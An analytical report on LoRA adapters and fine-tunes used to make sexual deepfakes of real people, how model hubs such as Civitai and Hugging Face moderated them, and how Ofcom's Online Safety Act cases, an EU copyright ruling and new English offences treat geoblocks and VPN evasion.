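Making an adapter of a real person takes photographs, a suitable graphics card and some patience. Hawkins and colleagues report that many uploaders said they had trained on as few as 20 photographs. Once an adapter is shared, anyone can download it and use it without photographs of their own, gaining an ability that the base model's developer may have left out or removed.

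The developers of the video model Wan, for example, reported filtering all inappropriate content out of its training data, but people can still fine-tune the published weights to produce such content, as Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) note in *From Celebrities to Anyone*. They collected sexual AI pictures and videos from a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, between January and March 2026. A commercial detector attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan.

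How much a fine-tune adds depends on what the base model could already do. Wang and colleagues gave 34 harmful prompts to 170 of the fine-tunes and 18 base models, and another AI model scored the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07. The fine-tunes averaged 3.42 on prompts that matched their advertised purpose, or 3.49 when the prompt included their makers' trigger words. The comparison is rough because the base models' average seems to cover all the prompts. The score also doesn't measure whether a picture looks like a particular person. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Stable Diffusion models can draw sexual images from simple prompts but are worse at depicting named individuals without further training, so fine-tunes may improve likeness most.

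The maker of an adapter has little control over where it is shared. Wang and colleagues found that 41% of the models in their study were copies from another hub. Most of these copies were on a single archive site that lists only copies, and the share on the other seven hubs was about 9%. Four developers had tried to protect 12 of their models by pasting 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions. The phrases made unauthorised copies easy to find, and on a hub with strict moderation they might get a copy deleted.

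### How many models depict real people?

The most detailed count of deepfake models dates from the end of 2024, before Civitai banned models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues collected the details of every model on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity". An initial check showed that almost all were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, so they counted every one as a deepfake model. They found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14,908,183 times since November 2022. Uploaders had tagged 80% of them as LoRA adapters.

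The researchers then looked more closely at a smaller group of models from Civitai and Hugging Face whose names included "Flux", "Stable Diffusion" or "SD". They removed rarely downloaded models and copies of the base models, and on Civitai they kept only adapters. They sorted the remaining 15,349 models by hand, using each model's name and description to judge whether it was meant to depict a real person. They counted a model named after a television character if it was evidently meant to look like the actor. Of the 15,349 models, 2,081 qualified, with 1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face.

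About 96% of those models depicted women, judging by the names. Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Forty-six of the 100 depicted people known for film or television, 25 for music, 14 for pornography and 13 for internet fame. Not everyone depicted on Civitai was famous in the usual sense, and one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

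A small number of accounts uploaded many of the "Celebrity" models. Of the 2,804 accounts that contributed, one uploaded 975 models and about half uploaded only one. Other users tipped roughly $1,500 in total for all the models, so tips are unlikely to have been the main motive.

Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released the first Flux model, and reached almost 2,400 in December. In the smaller group, 35% of Civitai's Flux adapters depicted real people, compared with 11% of its Stable Diffusion adapters. The share was 44% among Flux adapters uploaded in December. Within months of the model's release, people had downloaded the Flux deepfake adapters about 722,000 times, nearly as often as the Stable Diffusion ones (759,000).

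Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rise to Flux's better pictures and to how cheaply people could customise it. The timing fits, but a count of uploads can't separate Flux's effect from other causes, such as growth in Civitai's audience.

The tags are better evidence of how uploaders described their models than of how people used them. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but only 77 models "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid the blunter tags. Someone could make the same pictures using a model without those tags, and a person who downloaded a model tagged "sexy" may never have made a sexual picture with it. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, so they could not check what the models produced.

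Download counts don't measure how many people use the models or how many pictures they make either, since one person can download many models and make any number of pictures with each. The study also missed models that people kept private, and may have counted models twice if they were on both hubs. Hugging Face's download figures covered only a month, while Civitai's covered each model's lifetime, so the hubs' totals are not comparable.

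### What happened after Civitai's ban?

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, partly because of pressure from payment companies. 404 Media expected the ban to hamper the making of non-consensual AI pornography "at least temporarily". The ban removed many files. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That figure is plausible given the earlier count of 34,439, because five more months at December's rate would have added about 12,000, and some models of real people probably lacked the "Celebrity" tag.

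Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted their models, and volunteers used a Discord channel to organise an archive. Some shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. By July 2025, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models there, under names such as "Test model", and a separate website matched the old names to the new copies. Those copies make up about a tenth of the deleted models, but the share that survived could be much higher, since 404 Media searched only one hub and people could also have kept private copies.

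Later studies confirm that copies can outlast a ban. On the archive site, Wang and colleagues found 997 models that Civitai had already removed, including every kind of prohibited content. In the whole study, only 935 models, removed or not, depicted real people. That doesn't mean such models had become rare, because the researchers searched for keywords in names and descriptions and would have missed a file called "Test model". Neither figure measures the share of banned models that survived.

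Cui and colleagues collected working links to 4,216 models from the 4chan board and from guides that its users shared. The makers had advertised 1,451 of these as sexual, and 864 of those were adapters of particular people, almost all female celebrities. Nearly all the sexual models were available through one archive site. Of the models shared through that site, 63% had been deleted from their original hubs at least once. But because the researchers counted only working links, their figures exclude models that were no longer available anywhere.

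It is harder to tell whether users moved to other sites along with the files. Wang and colleagues describe a "sudden mass migration" to the archive site on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules and a month before it banned models of real people. Their evidence is the timing, but the archive site lists only copies, so one automated import could have produced the same spike. New Civitai uploads of the kinds of model they studied also barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

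*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) studied 282,154 comments posted on a different 4chan board between June and November 2025. Mentions of adapters, models and similar resources rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. Their data begin after the ban, so they could not compare this rise with the level before it. They also found guides with peer-to-peer download links to 156 adapters depicting 141 female celebrities. One commenter said a respected maker shared his work only this way "because he is American". If so, fear of American law changed how he distributed the files but did not stop him.

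### What can a hub do?

A hub can enforce an upload rule only if it can recognise what the rule forbids. An adapter is a file of numbers, so the easiest way to tell what it is for is to read the uploader's description. Wang and colleagues found that 80% of 942 Hugging Face pages storing files for the archive site had a missing or empty description. The hub could generate test pictures from every upload, but a picture of an unfamiliar woman doesn't show whether she is a real person. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring evidence of consent before hosting a model that depicts someone. This would at least give the hub a clear reason to refuse a model that is openly labelled as depicting a real person but comes without that evidence.

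Rules can also be unclear or leave gaps. Before the ban, Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people on its pages but allowed models that could make them, as long as the sample pictures were innocuous. Hawkins and colleagues thought that every model of a real person they found on Hugging Face probably broke the site's policy, which they quote as forbidding content published without the consent of the people represented. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade such models. The two may have read different versions, or disagreed about whether a model counts as content that represents somebody.

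Matching known files works better against unaltered copies. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and even a small change to a file produces a different one. Wagner and Cetinic had recorded the hashes of the models that Civitai deleted, and 404 Media used their data to find the copies on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could presumably have used the same list to block those files at upload. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share such lists. Such lists would not catch a newly trained adapter of the same person or a full model with the adapter merged into it.

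Suspending accounts might achieve more than deleting files one at a time, because a few people do much of the uploading. Only 424 accounts uploaded the 3,820 Hugging Face files that Wang and colleagues traced from the archive site. But Hugging Face doesn't seem to have relied on suspensions. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that most of the users it had identified in an earlier investigation still appeared to have accounts, although some or all of their content was gone. AI Forensics, which studied Grok's pictures, also found tools on Hugging Face for making sexual deepfakes, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

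Takedown requests rely on the person depicted to find the model. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a notice that Civitai placed on some bounties (offers of a reward for making something) that requested a real person's likeness. The notice allowed only work-safe images and non-commercial use, and it let the person or a legal representative ask for the bounty's removal. But someone who searches for their own name won't find an adapter called "LORA", and they can't ask a hub to remove a page they don't know about.

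Hubs can also look for prohibited models. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to produce photorealistic children, but they relied on names and descriptions, so they could have missed disguised models. Wang and colleagues later classified 1,105 models across the eight hubs as advertising sexual content involving minors, a category that includes both drawn and realistic characters.

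Civitai added a filter to its own image generator to block prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms, but when 404 Media tested it, it caught some celebrities and missed others. Add-on files can make a model stricter as well as more permissive. Civitai made a small one that steered images away from depicting children, and its generator loaded the file automatically whenever a prompt had a mature theme. Civitai had applied it to more than 1.4 million images by the evening of its first day.

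The base model's developer has fewer options after publishing the weights. Further training can undo the effects of filtering the training data and suppressing concepts, and people can easily distribute the result as an adapter.

### Does removal help if people can train their own?

Hawkins and colleagues doubt that filters and cleaner training data can do much when local fine-tuning is so easy. They still urge hubs to enforce their rules. The two positions are consistent because many people who would download an adapter would not train one themselves.

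The 4chan data support this distinction. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for pictures from people who could not or did not want to make their own. They matched only 62 of these requests to a reply that supplied a picture. The true number is probably higher, since their software missed some replies, but most people who asked seem to have got nothing. In July 2025 one user wrote that they had been unable to find adapters of two celebrities since Civitai's ban. This is only one comment, but it describes the kind of obstacle that removal is meant to create.

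Some people learn to get past such obstacles. Among 172 named users who posted AI pictures, 71 had started in another role, such as chatting or asking for help, and 40 of those had first exchanged messages with someone who taught others. More than 95% of posts were anonymous, so these users may not be typical. Still, the pattern suggests that a ban has less effect where experienced users teach newcomers.

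No study here measured whether people made fewer non-consensual images after the ban. To find out, researchers would need to count new images of the same people on the same sites from before May 2025 until well afterwards. On the existing evidence, removing adapters from large hubs probably deters casual users, but there is no reliable estimate of how many.

Any such benefit probably goes mainly to celebrities. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual pictures and videos and classified 55.8% as depicting people who were not celebrities, using a classifier that was right for 88 of 100 test images. Current tools can work from a single photograph, so someone targeting a colleague may not need an adapter of her. The detector attributed 36% of the fully generated celebrity pictures to SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model with many celebrity adapters, compared with 18% of the pictures of other people.

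A ban on models of real people also doesn't cover fine-tunes that depict no specific person. Of the 1,451 sexual models in the 4chan links, 587 were for a type of scene or a group of people with certain features. Banning these would affect much more lawful use, because many people make sexual pictures of fictional adults.

Users can run some fine-tunes without downloading them. Wang and colleagues found that two companies offered 3,930 of the models in their study through hosted services, where a region-specific output rule could still apply.

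## Does a geoblock satisfy the law if a VPN gets round it?

A model hub or hosted service that wants to follow one country's rules usually uses IP addresses to tell where its users are, so anyone with a VPN can get round the rule. The provider may still have complied, because a law may require only a reasonable attempt to keep people out. In Britain, the best evidence of what the Online Safety Act requires comes from Ofcom's cases against a discussion forum, a pornography site and several file-sharing services.

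### What gives a service "links with the UK"?

The Act applies to a user-to-user service only if the service has links with the UK. Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision* (2026), which fined the provider of the pornography site Fapello, treats any one of three links as enough. A service qualifies if it has a significant number of UK users or if the UK is one of its target markets. It also qualifies if it can be used in the UK and there are reasonable grounds to believe that what users post presents a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK.

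The Act doesn't specify how many UK users make a "significant" number. Ofcom takes this to mean a number that is material in the context of the service, which need not be large, and includes visitors who have never registered. Whether the UK is a target market depends partly on how the provider designs and promotes the service and how it earns revenue.

A geoblock is good evidence that a provider isn't targeting Britain. It also cuts the number of UK users, but not necessarily to zero, because the Act defines an individual UK user as somebody who is in the UK. A person in Leeds who connects through a Dutch server is still a UK user, although the provider's records show a Dutch visitor. If a site had 750,000 British visitors a month before a block and 2% of them carried on through a VPN, it would still have 15,000 UK users, and the provider could not easily count them.

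VPNs cause the most difficulty for the risk-based test. Read literally, the test covers almost any website with dangerous user content, because somebody in the UK can open the site through a VPN. Even an effective block on UK addresses would then not take a provider outside the Act's scope. A narrower reading, in which VPN access never counts, would let a provider block UK addresses while keeping a large UK audience that it knows uses VPNs.

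The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a suicide-prevention charity, argued in a letter to Ofcom that a forum still met both parts of the risk test after it blocked the UK. Ofcom does not appear to have said whether access through a VPN is enough by itself.

A service can also be within the Act's scope without breaking it. The Act's duties protect only people in the UK, so a provider that blocks UK users may still have duties but have already done everything Ofcom can require.

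### What does Ofcom expect of a block?

In guidance updated on 13 October 2025, Ofcom wrote that some services might prefer to keep people in the UK out instead of protecting them, and added, "That is their choice." A provider that blocks UK users must maintain the block consistently and must not promote ways round it, for instance by giving information about a VPN or linking to one.

In the same guidance, Ofcom acknowledges that VPNs are common, offer privacy and may let people avoid restrictions based on IP addresses. It does not tell providers to prevent this.

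The guidance describes how Ofcom chooses its cases, but does not say that a geoblock amounts to compliance. Ofcom gives priority to cases where action is likely to make people in the UK safer, particularly children. If a service already keeps most people in the UK out, Ofcom has less to gain from pursuing it. The provider therefore faces a lower risk of enforcement, but Ofcom has not found that it has met its duties.

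On the day it updated the guidance, Ofcom announced that it was closing its investigations into four file-sharing services because they had blocked UK users. It did so even though the guidance recognised that VPN users might get past such blocks. The investigations were part of a programme on child sexual abuse material. Ofcom reserved the right to reopen them and said it would keep monitoring whether the services were available in the UK.

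Two other file-sharing services stayed open to British users and introduced software that recognises known abuse images. Ofcom took no further action against them either, so adopting the safeguard had much the same result for providers as leaving the country. The safeguard is better for the children in the images, because the software can remove a picture for users everywhere, while a block leaves it available outside the UK.

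### The suicide forum

Ofcom's first investigation under the Act, which began on 9 April 2025, concerned a forum whose block had gaps. Ofcom found that the forum, which has an American provider, hosted illegal content that encourages or assists suicide. Ofcom has not named the forum or its provider.

The provider had repeatedly said that British rules didn't apply to it, according to Ofcom (2026). But on 1 July 2025 it began to block UK IP addresses at two web addresses that carried the same site. At first, the page that British visitors saw promoted ways round the block, but the provider removed that wording after Ofcom intervened. In October, Ofcom said the block had made people in the UK less likely to see illegal or harmful content. Ofcom kept this case open, unlike the four file-sharing cases, while it checked that the provider was maintaining the block.

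On 4 November the charity Samaritans gave Ofcom evidence of a mirror site, a copy of the forum at a third web address, which people with UK IP addresses could open directly. Ofcom (2025) verified this and reported that the copy was available until at least 12:18 pm on 6 November. It prioritised the case because it was concerned that the block was ineffective or that the provider hadn't maintained it consistently. It added that its approach to sites that geoblock the UK had not changed. Ofcom was therefore objecting to gaps in this block rather than to geoblocking.

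Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 on 13 May 2026. The mirror site was offline by then, but registered users in the UK could still reach the forum without a VPN, according to Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025). Ofcom concluded from this access and the risk of harm that the forum still had links with the UK.

Antoniou (2026), in *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement*, likewise attributes the forum's continuing UK links to the mirror site and registered users' continued access. Because Ofcom had found ways to reach the forum without a VPN, it could decide the case without settling whether VPN access alone would have been enough.

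Ofcom found that the provider had failed to assess the risk of illegal content properly, to remove such content swiftly and to give people easy ways to report it. A service open to British users has these duties. The Act doesn't require a geoblock, so the gaps in the provider's block were not themselves an offence. An effective block would have given Ofcom a reason not to pursue the other failures. Ofcom did take the provider's apparent attempts to restrict access into account when it set the fine.

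Ofcom gave the provider ten working days to comply and prepared to ask a court to make internet providers block the site. The forum then closed the log-in route. On 20 July Ofcom announced that "all possible legal routes under the Act have now been exhausted". People in the UK could still get in with a VPN, but the vast majority could not get in without one. A very small number of existing members still could, for technical reasons that did not appear to come from how the provider had set up the block.

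To get a court order, Ofcom would have needed to show that the provider was still breaking the law, not just that the site remained dangerous. Ofcom had found no further change that would materially reduce UK access without affecting users in other countries, and it cannot regulate a site's worldwide use.

Because VPNs hide users' locations, the forum cannot tell its British VPN users from the others. Any measure against the British users would therefore also burden people outside the UK, which limited what Ofcom believed it could require.

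No British court appears to have tested this view. An opponent could argue that a measure to protect UK users stays within the Act even if it inconveniences people elsewhere. The reply would be that checking every visitor worldwide to find a few in Britain is, in effect, regulating worldwide use.

Ofcom measured the block by the share of UK users it keeps out. This measure can mislead if the people most at risk are also the most determined to get in. Ofcom acknowledged that geoblocks do not remove all risk, especially for people who choose to use a VPN. LBC's *Ofcom will take no further legal action against suicide forum* reports that the Molly Rose Foundation called the decision "incomprehensible" and said more vulnerable people would come to harm.

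Ofcom also considered asking for an order that would take effect automatically if the forum dropped its block, but the Act provides no such mechanism. Ofcom is working with the government on whether to strengthen its powers. The provider had not paid the fine by 20 July.

### Did Ofcom's own use of a VPN undermine its case?

Preston Byrne, the forum's American lawyer, published an objection the evening before Ofcom announced the fine. He argued that Ofcom had proved only that the block worked, since its investigators needed a VPN to get past it. By his account, the provisional decision recorded that Ofcom had used a VPN to assess the site in January and February 2026, and that a charity had used one to create an account.

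Ofcom answered, in a passage Byrne quotes from the final decision, that it had entered the site "using log-in details provided by the Mental Health Foundation". It did not need a VPN at that point. Byrne replied that the charity had needed one to create the account in December 2025, so the evidence still depended on someone getting round the block. He said the forum had not applied the block to people who were already logged in because doing so could have broken the site, and that it released a fix on the day of the fine.

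An investigator can properly use a VPN to find out what a blocked site contains, because the posts are the same whichever country the reader is in. But to show that people in the UK can reach the site without a VPN, the investigator needs to visit it over an ordinary UK connection.

Ofcom had evidence of that kind from the mirror site, which was open to UK IP addresses. Byrne's complaint is mainly about the evidence Ofcom gathered after finding the mirror. He quotes a letter in which he told Ofcom that the forum took the mirror down as soon as Ofcom raised it. Even if it did, that does not show that the forum's block had been complete.

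His objection to the log-in evidence is stronger. An account that someone could create only with a VPN is poor evidence that ordinary newcomers in Britain could get in. But Ofcom's finding was about registered users. Someone who joined from Britain before July 2025 would not have needed a VPN to register, and could presumably have used the same log-in route afterwards. Ofcom has not said publicly how many such members there were.

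Byrne also accused Ofcom of approving the block in October and then changing its mind under political pressure. Ofcom had praised the block's effect but kept the investigation open, so "approving" overstates what happened. He says politics also explains why Ofcom issued the fine but closed five other cases after the services involved blocked the UK. The mirror site and the log-in gap could also explain the difference. But Ofcom does not appear to have published a comparison of how well the other services' blocks worked, so outsiders cannot check whether it applied the same standard to all of them.

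In July, after the forum had closed the log-in route, Ofcom said it had identified nothing further that the provider should do. This contradicts Byrne's prediction in May that Ofcom would be satisfied only if the forum continually verified its users' identities.

### Fapello: in scope, but without a finding

Ofcom decided the Fapello case on 8 July 2026, twelve days before its statement about the forum, and published the decision on 18 August. Fapello let users upload pornographic pictures and videos, so its provider needed highly effective age checks from 25 July 2025. It had none until 27 November. On 13 January 2026 the provider replaced the checks with a block on UK IP addresses and told Ofcom that the site no longer had links to the UK.

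Ofcom wrote that the service was within the Act's scope during the period under investigation "(and remains in scope)". This appears to reject the provider's argument, but Ofcom did not explain which link with the UK remained after the block. Its detailed reasons concern the earlier period. Ofcom considered the site's number of UK visitors significant, at roughly 650,000 to 850,000 a month between September and December 2025. Its alternative ground was the risk that children would see pornography there. It did not consider the UK a target market, because it had found nothing on the site aimed at British users.

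Perhaps Ofcom believed that enough people were still visiting through VPNs, or that the possibility of VPN access meant the risk test still applied. Either explanation would bring Ofcom close to the literal reading of the Act. But that would be a significant position to take in four words in brackets, so the phrase is weak evidence of a settled policy on VPN users.

Blocking UK users did not cancel the provider's earlier breach or end its duty to answer Ofcom's questions. Ofcom fined the provider £600,000 for the four months without age checks. It added £30,000 because the provider had not properly answered a request for information, and set a further penalty of £200 a day from 9 July, almost six months after the block began.

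Ofcom treated the age checks and the later block as mitigating factors, writing that the provider had tried to keep UK users out "in apparent good faith". It made no formal findings on the provider's age-check duties from 27 November 2025 onward and reserved its position on continuing compliance. Ofcom therefore did not rule on whether the block was adequate, or whether the age checks that the site used instead for almost seven weeks of that period were.

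The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body for companies that provide age checks, says in a post quoted in Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement* that Ofcom deliberately left open whether geoblocking is sufficient. This is a fair account of the decision. The association also believes that sites still in scope because of their VPN users "need to use additional, available measures" to flag visitors who are probably in Britain. It suggests using browser signals, choice of content and network delay.

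Ofcom imposed no such requirement on Fapello. Its statement about the forum twelve days later also fits poorly with a general duty to look for British VPN users, because Ofcom had identified no further change that would materially reduce their access without affecting users worldwide. Browser settings and network delay are also unreliable evidence of a VPN user's location. The association's members might gain business from a broader duty, which is a reason to treat its reading with some care.

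In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, a post on his internet law blog, Smith (2026) argues that companies should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what the law requires of them. A provider that maintains a full UK block can predict fairly well that Ofcom will give its case low priority, but it cannot tell from the Fapello decision whether it must still write risk assessments for the UK.

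### What did the EU's highest court decide about VPNs?

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed VPNs directly in a copyright dispute, *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting and Others* (2026). In 2021 the Anne Frank Stichting and other institutions published a free scholarly edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts online. Copyright had expired in Belgium and several other countries, but parts of the manuscripts are protected in the Netherlands until 2037. The publishers geoblocked the countries where copyright remained and asked visitors to confirm that they were in a country where it had expired.

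The Anne Frank Fonds, which holds the copyright, sued because Dutch readers could get round the block with a VPN. The case depended on whether the publishers had communicated the manuscripts to the public in the Netherlands, which only the copyright holder can authorise under EU law. Mondaq's *Copyright Without Digital Borders?* explains that communication to the public requires an act of communication and a public that receives it. Putting the manuscripts online was plainly an act of communication, so the harder question was whether Dutch readers were part of that public.

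On 9 July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an effective geoblock can limit a work's public to people in the permitted countries. The mere possibility that someone will use a VPN does not necessarily extend that public to the Netherlands, where access was blocked. The Court confirmed in its press release (2026) that a work can therefore go online free of charge where its copyright has expired, even if it is still in copyright elsewhere in the EU. According to *Geo-Blocking, VPNs and Territorial Reach*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the block has to be "effective" and "state of the art".

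If a publisher infringed copyright whenever someone used a VPN to reach a blocked work, it might have to withhold the work from the whole EU because one country still protected it. But a publisher could install a token block and ignore the copyright holder if any block were enough to avoid infringement. Ofcom faces a similar choice when it interprets "capable of being used" in the UK.

The Court's Advocate General, an adviser whose opinions are not binding, had also proposed in January that an effective block could prevent infringement. He would judge its effectiveness in light of all the circumstances, including non-technical measures that discourage access. Mondaq's *Geo-blocking, VPNs And Copyright*, a commentary on that opinion, adds that the website must not encourage people to get round the block, much as Ofcom requires.

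The Court interpreted EU law at the request of the Dutch Supreme Court, which has to decide the case by applying the test to the publishers' actual block. The Dutch court had also asked whether the publisher or the VPN company would be responsible if VPN use did count as infringement, according to PPC Land's *Anne Frank fund loses EU court fight over geo blocked website*. This question seems to matter much less if the block is effective, because the publisher has then not communicated the work to the Dutch public.

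### How far do the British and European standards agree?

Ofcom and the Court of Justice both accept that a geoblock can satisfy the law even if a determined person can get round it, but the provider must still keep ordinary visitors out. Their decisions differ in what an adequate block achieves and in how firmly they settle the question.

| | Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act | Court of Justice, on copyright |
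|---|---|---|
| What the decision turns on | Whether a service has UK links, has met its duties and is a priority for enforcement | Whether a work has reached the public in a country where it is in copyright |
| What makes a block good enough | The provider maintains it consistently and does not promote ways round it | It is effective and state of the art |
| Effect of VPN access | Has not stopped Ofcom from closing cases, but may keep a service in scope | Does not by itself make the publication an infringement |
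| What a good block achieves | A lower risk of enforcement, with the legal position still open | No infringement in the blocked country |
| Authority | A regulator's decisions, which no British court appears to have reviewed | A judgment that binds courts throughout the EU |

A "state of the art" standard can also become stricter as technology improves. If reliable VPN detection became common and affordable, a publisher might have to adopt it to remain protected by the ruling. Ofcom's guidance sets no equivalent standard. But Ofcom's view that nothing more could usefully keep British users out of the forum depended on the tools available in July 2026, so better tools could change it.

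The harm done when a few people get past a block also depends on what is being blocked. A copyright holder loses relatively little if a few Dutch readers get past, and more as their number grows. But one person who gets past a block on dangerous material may suffer grave harm, and one VPN user who makes an intimate image of a colleague can cause most of the harm that a rule against such images is meant to prevent. A court that accepts some evasion in a copyright case may therefore accept less in a case about abusive pictures.

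The Anne Frank judgment would be only indirect authority in such a case. It does not bind British courts, because the UK has left the EU. It also interprets a copyright directive, not the Digital Services Act or the EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images.

### What carries over to an AI model?

None of these British cases concerned an AI model, but Ofcom's guidance applies to all user-to-user services. It should therefore cover a model hub that lets users share pictures or files and, like Civitai, blocks the whole UK.

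The forum case shows that such a hub would need to block every web address that carries the site, including copies under other names. It would also have to apply the block to existing account holders and to automated downloads through its API. The hub could use the block page to explain its decision and ask visitors to write to their Member of Parliament, as Civitai did, but it could not recommend a VPN there.

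A region-specific output rule differs from full withdrawal because the service remains open to British users. X stayed available in the UK when it geoblocked one kind of Grok picture, so it could hardly claim that it no longer had links there. Ofcom's policy on services that choose to leave is therefore little help to a company that withholds a single feature. The company still has to assess risks, remove illegal content and handle complaints. Its output rule could count as one of the proportionate measures the Act requires, but Ofcom has not yet decided how much weight to give such a rule if users can get round it with a VPN.

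Some AI services fall outside these duties. A developer that publishes a model on its own website, where visitors cannot post anything, is not running a user-to-user service. Many stand-alone image generators are not user-to-user services either. Smith also mentions that ministers have powers to bring AI-generated illegal content into the Act. If they use them, the new regulations might treat UK links or blocks differently.

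Closing a gap in a geoblock also achieves less when the site offers model files. People had to return to the forum and the pornography site to see new material, so closing the gap ended most of the access, but somebody who wants a model needs to get in only once. The forum's mirror site was open to British visitors for at least two days after Samaritans reported it. If a hub left a copy of its site open for that long, people in Britain would keep every model they had downloaded, even after the hub restored the block.

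## Which other people and companies can the law act on?

After a hub blocks Britain, it can't control what someone in Leeds does with a model they already downloaded, but English criminal law still applies to them. Lawmakers have also created offences for people who make or supply certain image tools, and duties for social networks and search engines. These laws depend on different facts from a geoblock, so a VPN or a home computer may get around the block without making illegal conduct legal.

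### The person who makes the picture

In 2025 Parliament created the English offences of making and requesting intimate images, but a minister had to set the start date. Davies-Jones (2026), in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, told the chair of the Commons Justice Committee that she had signed the regulations on 15 January, the day after X announced its geoblock. The offences took effect on 6 February.

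The offences are in Part 7 of the 2025 Act. To convict someone of creating an image, a prosecutor must show that the defendant intentionally made something that looks like a photograph or film of another person, and that the person appears in it to be an adult in an intimate state. The prosecutor must also show that the person did not consent and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had. In judging that belief, a court considers any steps the defendant took to find out whether the person consented.

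The offence doesn't cover cartoons, because they don't look like photographs. It also doesn't cover an edit that changes only the background of an existing nude photograph, because the edit exposes nothing new and adds nobody to the picture.

None of these elements depends on where the software runs. If someone in Leeds connects to a hosted service through a Dutch VPN server, the service may apply its Dutch rule because the user appears to be in the Netherlands. But the offence depends on the user's actual location, which is still England.

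With a hosted service, the user writes the prompt and the company's computers generate the picture. The Act does not specify whether the user or the company "creates" it, but the user seems the more natural answer because they decide what the picture will show.

The requesting offence may apply too. It covers a request directed to a particular person or made available to people generally, wherever in the world they are, even if nobody makes the image. A public post that tags the Grok account easily qualifies. Whether a private prompt qualifies is less clear, because software receives it, although English statutes normally count the company behind the software as a person.

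A prompt typed into an offline model doesn't go to another person or company, so only the offence of creating an image seems to apply to local use, and only once an image exists. A failed attempt on a local model may therefore be legal even if sending the same prompt to a hosted service is illegal.

The offences are part of the law of England and Wales, although armed forces law also covers service personnel who commit the equivalent of the creating offence. Part 7 does not extend either offence to British people abroad. A Londoner who makes such a picture on holiday in Spain would probably be subject to Spanish law instead.

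### What it takes to catch someone

A hosted service may have a record of the prompt, the account and the payment card. A VPN hides the user's home IP address from the service but not these records, so police may still be able to identify the user if the company cooperates. Getting that cooperation may take longer if the company is abroad.

When someone runs a model locally, no company holds such records. Police will probably learn of the picture only if the maker shares it, somebody finds it on the computer, or officers seize the computer for another reason. A maker who never shows the picture to anyone still commits the offence but is unlikely to be discovered.

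Public requests, such as those on the 4chan board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, are easier to find. If the requesting offence had been in force at the time, anyone in England who asked there for an intimate picture of a real person without that person's consent could have committed it. But nearly all the posts were anonymous. The law firm DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026) describes enforcement in an anonymous digital world as "the real test".

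Even with the picture, police need to prove who made it, which can be difficult if several people use the computer. Saved prompts, source photographs of the victim or messages boasting about the result could provide evidence. The accused can also avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse, a defence that ministers must review within two years of the offence taking effect.

Prosecutors have up to three years after this offence to start a case, as long as they do so within six months of having enough evidence. Minor offences in a magistrates' court normally have a limit of six months from the offence, which would protect many people who made pictures in secret. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine or both.

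After a conviction, the court can treat the picture, and anything that contains it, as used to commit the offence, so it can confiscate the offender's computer. This is one of the few ways the law can separate a local user from a model, but it does not affect copies kept elsewhere.

### The person who makes or supplies the tool

In April 2026 Parliament passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a generator of purported intimate images. The offence took effect on 29 June. A generator can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which seems broad enough to include a LoRA adapter. The maximum sentence is three years, compared with six months for using a generator to make an image.

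The offence depends on what a reasonable person would think the tool is for, so a supplier can't avoid it just by labelling an undressing app "for entertainment only". A general-purpose model such as FLUX.2 klein probably falls outside the offence, because a reasonable person would see it as a tool for making all kinds of pictures. That could change if a developer advertised how readily its model undressed people in photographs.

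The definition covers tools for making intimate pictures of a person even if that person consents. A supplier has a defence if it proves it took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. A hosted service could check that the face in an uploaded photograph belongs to the account holder, filter the results and suspend anyone who misuses it.

A developer of an open-weight model has to take most of its steps before release. It could argue that filtering the training data was all it could reasonably do. A prosecutor could reply that keeping the weights private was also a reasonable step. The Act does not settle whether filtering alone is enough, which matters most for models that fall between general-purpose models and tools sold for digitally undressing people.

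Under this offence, someone who trains an undressing adapter at home "makes or adapts" a generator even if they never share it. The offence does not cover possession, so a person who only downloads the finished file does not commit it. They commit the separate creating offence only if they use the file to make a picture without consent.

An adapter trained on an actor's face is a harder case, because the base model determines whether it produces portraits or pornography. The offence covers tools for "facilitating" intimate images, so whether it covers the adapter could depend on the uploader's description and sample pictures. A model that draws sexual pictures of invented people seems to fall outside the offence, since its pictures don't show a real person.

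The Act also applies to British nationals and companies that make or supply these tools abroad. A director who consents to a company's offence commits it too. The Act is harder to enforce against a foreign hobbyist who uploads an adapter from home, even if an English court decides that the supply took place in England.

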